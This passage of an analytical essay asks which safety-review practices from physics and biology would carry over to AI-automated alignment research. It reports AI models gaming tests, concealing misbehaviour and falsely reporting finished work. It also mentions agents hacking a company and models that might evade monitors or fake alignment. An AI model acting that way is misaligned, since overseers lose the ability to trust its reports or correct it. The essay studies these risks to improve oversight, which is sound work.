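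Even a review with good access can be out of date when it is published. METR published its second review of the August report 113 days after the date the report describes. METR's analysis suggests that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. At that rate, they would have made about seven months of progress at the earlier pace in those 113 days. The physicists who reviewed RHIC could take ten weeks over their report because the way gold nuclei collide would not change in the meantime.

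Secrecy makes the delay worse, since few outsiders can keep up with the work between reviews, and it makes shared standards harder to build. Cotra complains that companies do not make structured claims about risk that others can verify or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good results on a company's alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on them.

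### When the model supplies the evidence

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a model's behaviour can make a measurement unreliable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of a software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup, for instance by exploiting faults in the test instead of doing the task. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It concluded, partly from test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

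For that evaluation, METR could at least read the model's visible reasoning, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Reviewers rely heavily on this text to learn why a model did something. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and the institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading it. The technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than its authors had expected.

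The people doing the checking also depend on AI. Taylor and colleagues note that companies now commonly use one language model to monitor another. METR used free access to Anthropic's models during its assessment of Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. METR's staff could check the analysis, and using AI doesn't mean it was wrong. But as the amount of evidence grows, reviewers will face the same pressure as the companies to let AI systems read most of it.

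### Can gradual deployment replace the cosmic-ray argument?

When assessing the colliders, physicists could point to billions of years of natural collisions, but there is no comparable natural record for AI systems that do research. Anthropic's nearest substitute is its experience with earlier models. Its *Risk Report* claims that this experience makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The report also lists as an important limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers scale it up. The RHIC panel could use nuclear theory to judge whether iron collisions were a fair substitute for gold, but AI researchers have no theory they can reliably use to judge when an earlier model is a fair substitute for a later one.

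Still, there is a good case that AI developers have an advantage the physicists lacked, because they can release systems gradually, watch what goes wrong, and correct it while the damage is small. Ord and colleagues regretted having no small collider catastrophes to count, but AI has already had some small accidents. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated the incident. Such an episode gives researchers records of what the agents did and a chance to test their explanations, which calculations about strangelets could not provide.

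METR drew some reassurance from such failures in its June evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents, which the company then reported to METR. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It would have been more worrying if the company had found no incidents and had no monitoring that could have caught them.

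This kind of evidence is most useful for frequent, visible failures. A clean record, such as RHIC's 25 years of safe operation, reveals much less about rare catastrophes. A company that had trained 30 models, each with an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster, would still have had a 74 per cent chance of a clean record. Later models may also be more dangerous than earlier ones, unlike later gold collisions.

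Hidden failures are even harder to review. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. Fewer incidents could therefore mean either that alignment research is working or that monitoring is failing, and reviewers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell which.

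## Which features of the earlier reviews would carry over to automated alignment research?

Several features would carry over with some changes, including independent safety arguments, a published report and a rule for reopening the review when a premise fails. Two features that were important in the earlier reviews would not carry over. Physicists could cite natural collisions as evidence that a collider was safe, but AI companies have no comparable natural record. The NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that broke its guidelines, but the leading AI companies don't depend on grants.

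Judgements below that carry no author's name are inferences from the earlier cases, not published findings.

### Published arguments about the comparison

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND Corporation report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concludes that none of the four is a complete model, and that the best one depends on what kind of AI people build. If dangerous AI needs enormous resources and hardware that governments can monitor, the rules for nuclear technology may be useful, but if almost anyone can build it, the shared norms and trusted institutions of genetic engineering may work better.

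Vermeer cites US export controls on encryption as a warning. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export for about two decades, but determined users still obtained it, because software and knowledge are much harder to control than objects. Alignment research is also mostly software and knowledge. But the training run that relies on it needs a large data centre, so the run would be easier for outsiders to check than the research.

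Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, was more confident that the biologists' methods would transfer. Jordan proposed review committees for AI research, modelled mainly on the biosafety committees that American research institutions run. By September 2019, 1,362 of these biosafety committees had registered with the NIH. Under Jordan's proposal, riskier projects would get closer scrutiny. But such committees review a written plan before the work begins, and Jordan was writing before AI agents could run thousands of experiments with no separate plan for each.

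A more sceptical essay in Issues in Science and Technology concludes that researchers' voluntary pauses have rarely, if ever, been enough and that no past case is a perfect analogy for AI. One of its examples is the polygraph. American courts, advised by scientists, largely kept its results out of criminal trials, but by 1983 employers and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year. A review has little effect where nobody has to follow it, and one AI company's review would not bind its rivals.

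The argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) weakens the comparison with Asilomar in particular, though the paper discusses neither Asilomar nor the colliders. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that in most sciences later experiments expose earlier mistakes. The biologists of 1975 counted on this when they started with strict rules and planned to relax them. But if an alignment team wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe, the company may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake, and the harm could be catastrophic. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, so the comparison with Asilomar works better now than it will for stronger models.

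### A pause with a stated end condition

The 1974 pause was to last until a planned meeting, and the 2012 pause until officials had settled the rules for further work. Companies could similarly agree not to train a more powerful model with AI-devised methods until, for example, an outside team had reproduced the main results.

Vermeer thinks a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks. A 2023 open letter called for a halt to the most advanced AI development, but Vermeer says even many of its signatories ignored it. Vermeer attributes the success of the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments to a small community with shared norms and a narrow technical question. The human gene-editing community was larger and faced harder ethical questions, and public calls for restraint did not stop a Chinese scientist from announcing the first gene-edited babies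 in 2018.

Concern inside the industry has grown since Vermeer wrote, as the employees' letter of July 2026 shows. But the companies would still struggle to check on one another. A rival cannot easily tell whether a new model's training method came from a person or an AI system, and the company that made the model can profit from the method without publishing it. Nobody inspected laboratories in 1974 either, but a biologist who broke the pause would have had to publish the experiment to get credit for it.

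A pause therefore looks workable inside one company. A pause among several companies would need to cover something outsiders can observe, such as the start of a very large training run. It would also need to last until a specific question is answered. OpenAI's pause of August 2026 and Anthropic's delay to its next model were instead set for fixed periods, which are easier to keep to but don't establish whether the problem has gone away.

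### Safeguards graded by risk

At Asilomar, biologists matched the strength of the laboratory barriers to the estimated danger of each experiment. For alignment research, the equivalent of a stronger barrier would be more checking by people before anyone relies on a result. The amount of checking would depend on how easily someone could tell that the result was wrong.

Some alignment work is fairly easy to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults that public tests can measure, including deception and flattery of users. The best methods significantly reduced the faults while largely preserving the model's other abilities. The improvements also appeared in a test the agents had not trained on, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and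 in models up to 4.7 times larger.

Other work has no such test. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria for success. One example is deciding what a model's good behaviour in an experiment implies about a much more capable successor. People do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but they make systematic errors on the hard ones. Results like those of Chen and colleagues might need only light review, whereas a conclusion about a model's successor would need the strictest review.

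Grading would probably carry over, but the requirements would have to become stricter over time. The NIH lowered its requirements as biologists learned that their bacteria were harmless, whereas AI systems that design experiments become more capable with each generation, so last year's level of checking may no longer be adequate. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend strengthening controls as automation increases.

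They also propose two thresholds for doing so. Companies would cross the higher one when AI agents could, in roughly a year, reach catastrophic capabilities, such as the ability to kill tens of millions of people. The agents would have to do this with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power used to train leading models. But Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". Crossing one doesn't require a company to do anything, whereas the NIH's levels determined which laboratory a biologist had to use.

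### Several independent safety arguments

Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that black holes from the LHC would be harmless, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. A safety case for an AI model could do the same. One argument might rest on tests of the model's behaviour, another on its internal workings, and a third on evidence that monitoring would catch any misbehaviour in time.

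The following example uses invented numbers to show how much a second argument could add. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. There is a 10 per cent chance that its argument is unsound, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent. By the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to colliders, the total risk is:

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

That is about one in a thousand, or a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

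Suppose the company adds a second argument, also with a 10 per cent chance of being unsound, and the risk stays at one in a million as long as either argument holds. If the two fail independently, there is a 1 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.1) that both fail. Multiplying this by the 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in that case gives about one in ten thousand, so the second argument removes roughly nine-tenths of the risk. It would take four independent arguments of this quality to reduce the risk from error to the one in a million originally claimed.

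If the same AI model wrote or checked both arguments, one blind spot could make both fail. If each argument fails with probability p and their failures have correlation r, the chance that both fail is p² + r × p × (1 − p). The correlation is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the arguments always fail together.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides some realistic values for r. It compares the mistakes language models made when asked which of two answers was better. The table applies the paper's correlations to the invented example.

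| Correlation between failures | Where the correlation comes from | Chance that both arguments fail | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.07 | A leading model paired with a small, freely downloadable one | 1.6% | 1 in 6,000 |
| 0.21 | Ten judges built from five small downloadable models | 2.9% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 0.56 | Three leading models from different companies | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
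| 1 | Arguments that always fail together | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

At a correlation of 0.56, the second argument removes only about 40 per cent of the risk, instead of the 90 per cent it would remove if the two were uncorrelated. The 0.56 correlation comes from models made by three competing companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Two arguments from one model would probably be at least as correlated.

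Choosing the better of two answers is much simpler than assessing a safety case, so these correlations are only a rough proxy, but they are worrying. The three leading models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Hossain and colleagues calculate that the three provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. By the same formula, no number of judges with that correlation would provide as much information as two independent ones. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's independent information, but a majority vote of the three leading models alone was still slightly more accurate.

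Other studies suggest that the problem grows as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend and warns that as models' faults become harder for people to see, people will rely more on AI checkers, whose mistakes will also have become more alike.

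Arguments can also fail together even when every study is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers, each with some evidence that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own aims. If all ten assume the same theory of why models behave as they do, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would.

People make shared errors too. Ord and colleagues mention five prominent papers on protein structures that were retracted because one data-processing mistake had turned the molecules into their mirror images. They also note that biologists miscounted human chromosomes as 48, rather than 46, for more than thirty years. So arguments written by different people would not automatically be independent. But AI agents have an additional reason to share errors, because thousands of them may be copies of one model.

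Safety techniques can share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They also check seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest techniques, including the standard method of training models on human ratings, were vulnerable to the same five conditions, such as a model learning early on to fake good behaviour.

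Another pair of techniques clearly shared only one weakness, the danger that good behaviour learned in training will not extend to new situations. One technique has two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and the other alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai reasoned from the literature instead of running experiments, and call their analysis exploratory.

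The use of several independent arguments would carry over and may be the most valuable feature, but a company can't get its benefit by asking the same model for another argument. The arguments need to use different methods and assumptions, and preferably different people should check them.

### A second panel and an opposing team

CERN's second panel could only check a report, since it could not rebuild the LHC. A second team reviewing alignment research could also repeat many of the experiments within days if it had access to the model and the code.

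The second check would add less if both teams relied on similar AI systems. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that when two AI overseers agree, nothing signals whether both are right or both are wrong. As a partial remedy, the researchers asked each overseer about a claim and its logical opposite. An overseer that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. The researchers also trained a detector on both models' internal activity to rank the claims the models agreed on by how likely each was to be a shared mistake.

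Calogero's proposal for an opposing team, which CERN did not adopt, would be more useful for reviewing automated alignment research than it would have been for a collider. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one team tells an AI agent to hide errors in research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Since the first team would know where the errors were, it could count how many the second team missed, a measure of reliability that the RHIC panel never had for its own review.

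That measure would be limited because planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For instance, when testing a model for hidden scheming, an agent might give the test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. A reviewer looking for ordinary human mistakes could easily miss that.

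### A published report open to attack

Kent could find the flaws in the RHIC report because the panel had published its figures and reasoning. A company could publish its safety case in the same way, and outside critics now have AI tools that Kent lacked. But these critics would often need data that companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold. Anthropic, for example, has redacted parts of METR's work.

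Even a complete report might be harder to find mistakes in than the RHIC panel's. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes that remain in AI-written research to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice. Current models already overstate what they have done. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, in 29 per cent of attempts the model falsely reported that it had finished. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

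The amount of material is another obstacle. Kent had a single report and a few related papers to read, whereas an AI-run programme might produce thousands of results. A company could have an AI agent select the most important papers for reviewers, but then the reviewers would have to trust the agent's selection. Bowkis and colleagues instead propose that an agent periodically write a few new papers summarising what the whole collection established. The company would score these papers by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them.

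Publishing an AI-written safety case would still be useful, because a critic needs to find only one false step. But if nobody finds a flaw, that is weaker evidence of soundness than it would be for a short report written by physicists.

### A risk limit fixed beforehand

None of the earlier reviews began with an agreed limit on the probability of catastrophe. A company or government could set one for AI without any new technical knowledge, and setting it early would stop the company from choosing a limit to fit its results. People have seldom proposed figures. AI Impacts found that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson might accept a risk of extinction as high as 2 per cent in exchange for AI answering humanity's greatest questions. That risk amounts to about 160 million expected deaths and is thousands of times the limit attributed to Compton.

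Showing that a model meets a strict limit would be much harder. In the worked example, even two fully independent arguments left a risk of one in ten thousand, which is 800,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe killed all of roughly eight billion people. Kent guessed that most people would have tolerated fewer than ten expected deaths from RHIC. A safety case built from arguments that each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong can't come close to that limit, even if every other calculation in it is careful.

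The NIH's rule for weakened bacteria is a more practical precedent, because it limited something a laboratory could measure. A comparable rule for alignment research might limit the share of planted errors that a review misses. Outsiders could then check whether the company had kept to its own standard, though meeting it would not prove that the risk of catastrophe was low.

### Reviewers without a stake

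Reviewer independence is hard to carry over because the earlier reviews mostly lacked it. The experts at Asilomar, Brookhaven, CERN and Geneva nearly all belonged to the field under review. Outside evaluators of AI are more independent in some ways, since their research doesn't depend on whether a company's next model goes ahead, but they do depend on companies for access.

AI reviewers could show something like favouritism even though they have no careers to protect and nothing to gain. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges shared some of the weaker models' mistakes and therefore marked them as correct. The same could happen when a company's model reviews research by another of the company's models.

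The seven residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who judged recombinant DNA research are a better precedent for part of reviewing automated alignment research. Laypeople like them could decide how much risk is acceptable, or whether a company has followed its own rules. They would find it harder to judge whether an experiment on today's model reveals anything about next year's, because specialists don't know how to judge that either.

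### Funding as the means of enforcement

The NIH could enforce its guidelines because university biologists needed its grants. That method would still work for alignment research at universities, and governments could attach conditions to any research they fund. But funding conditions would not cover the most important work, which leading companies fund with money from investors and customers.

Biotechnology companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, but an AI company that takes time to check its research may lose customers to a rival that does not. Dung and Mai similarly expect private companies to avoid safer techniques that produce less capable models, for fear of falling behind.

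Fines are the nearest existing substitute for the threat of losing funding, but they are small. The maximum fine for a first violation of New York's law is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers, whereas a university laboratory that broke the NIH's rules could lose most of its income.

### Reopening the review when a premise fails

CERN reviewed the LHC again when its first argument weakened, but as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval after its panel changed its reasoning. A company could avoid that failure by listing in advance the premises of its safety case and the evidence that would overturn each one.

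Many of those premises will not last long. For example, METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because Anthropic's July models had limited ability. A single change can also undermine many results at once. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to manipulate its own training. Every paper that had assumed this was impossible would then become unreliable.

*Issues in Science and Technology* recommends recurring reviews for AI in general. Companies could also copy the stricter rule in the 2026 American policy on dangerous pathogens, which requires researchers to stop at once if their work unexpectedly looks dangerous.

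This feature would carry over well, because it needs no agreement between companies and no new theory. But a premise can fail without anyone noticing, particularly if a model has learned to hide the evidence. The company may also have no alternative ready when the review reopens, since Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

### The cosmic-ray argument and review at publication

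Alignment research has no evidence comparable to the Moon's survival because, as Bowkis and colleagues explain, nobody can safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply.

Experience with earlier models is also less independent than the evidence from the Moon, which came from natural cosmic rays that had no connection to the LHC. In the kind of programme that Bowkis and colleagues analyse, each generation of AI systems helps to show that the next one is safe, so a mistake about an early generation can affect the evidence for all the later ones.

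Review at publication came too late to stop anyone from making the H5N1 viruses. It would also come too late for automated alignment research, where the main danger comes from a company's own use of a mistaken result. That use could begin months before the result is published, or even if it never is. A useful review would have to happen before the company trains or deploys a model that depends on the result.

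Withholding papers can backfire, as the essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* recounts. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish their work on nuclear fission, and some journals eventually agreed to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed that articles on fission had become scarce in the *Physical Review*, concluded that a bomb must be possible, and pressed their government harder to take the possibility seriously.
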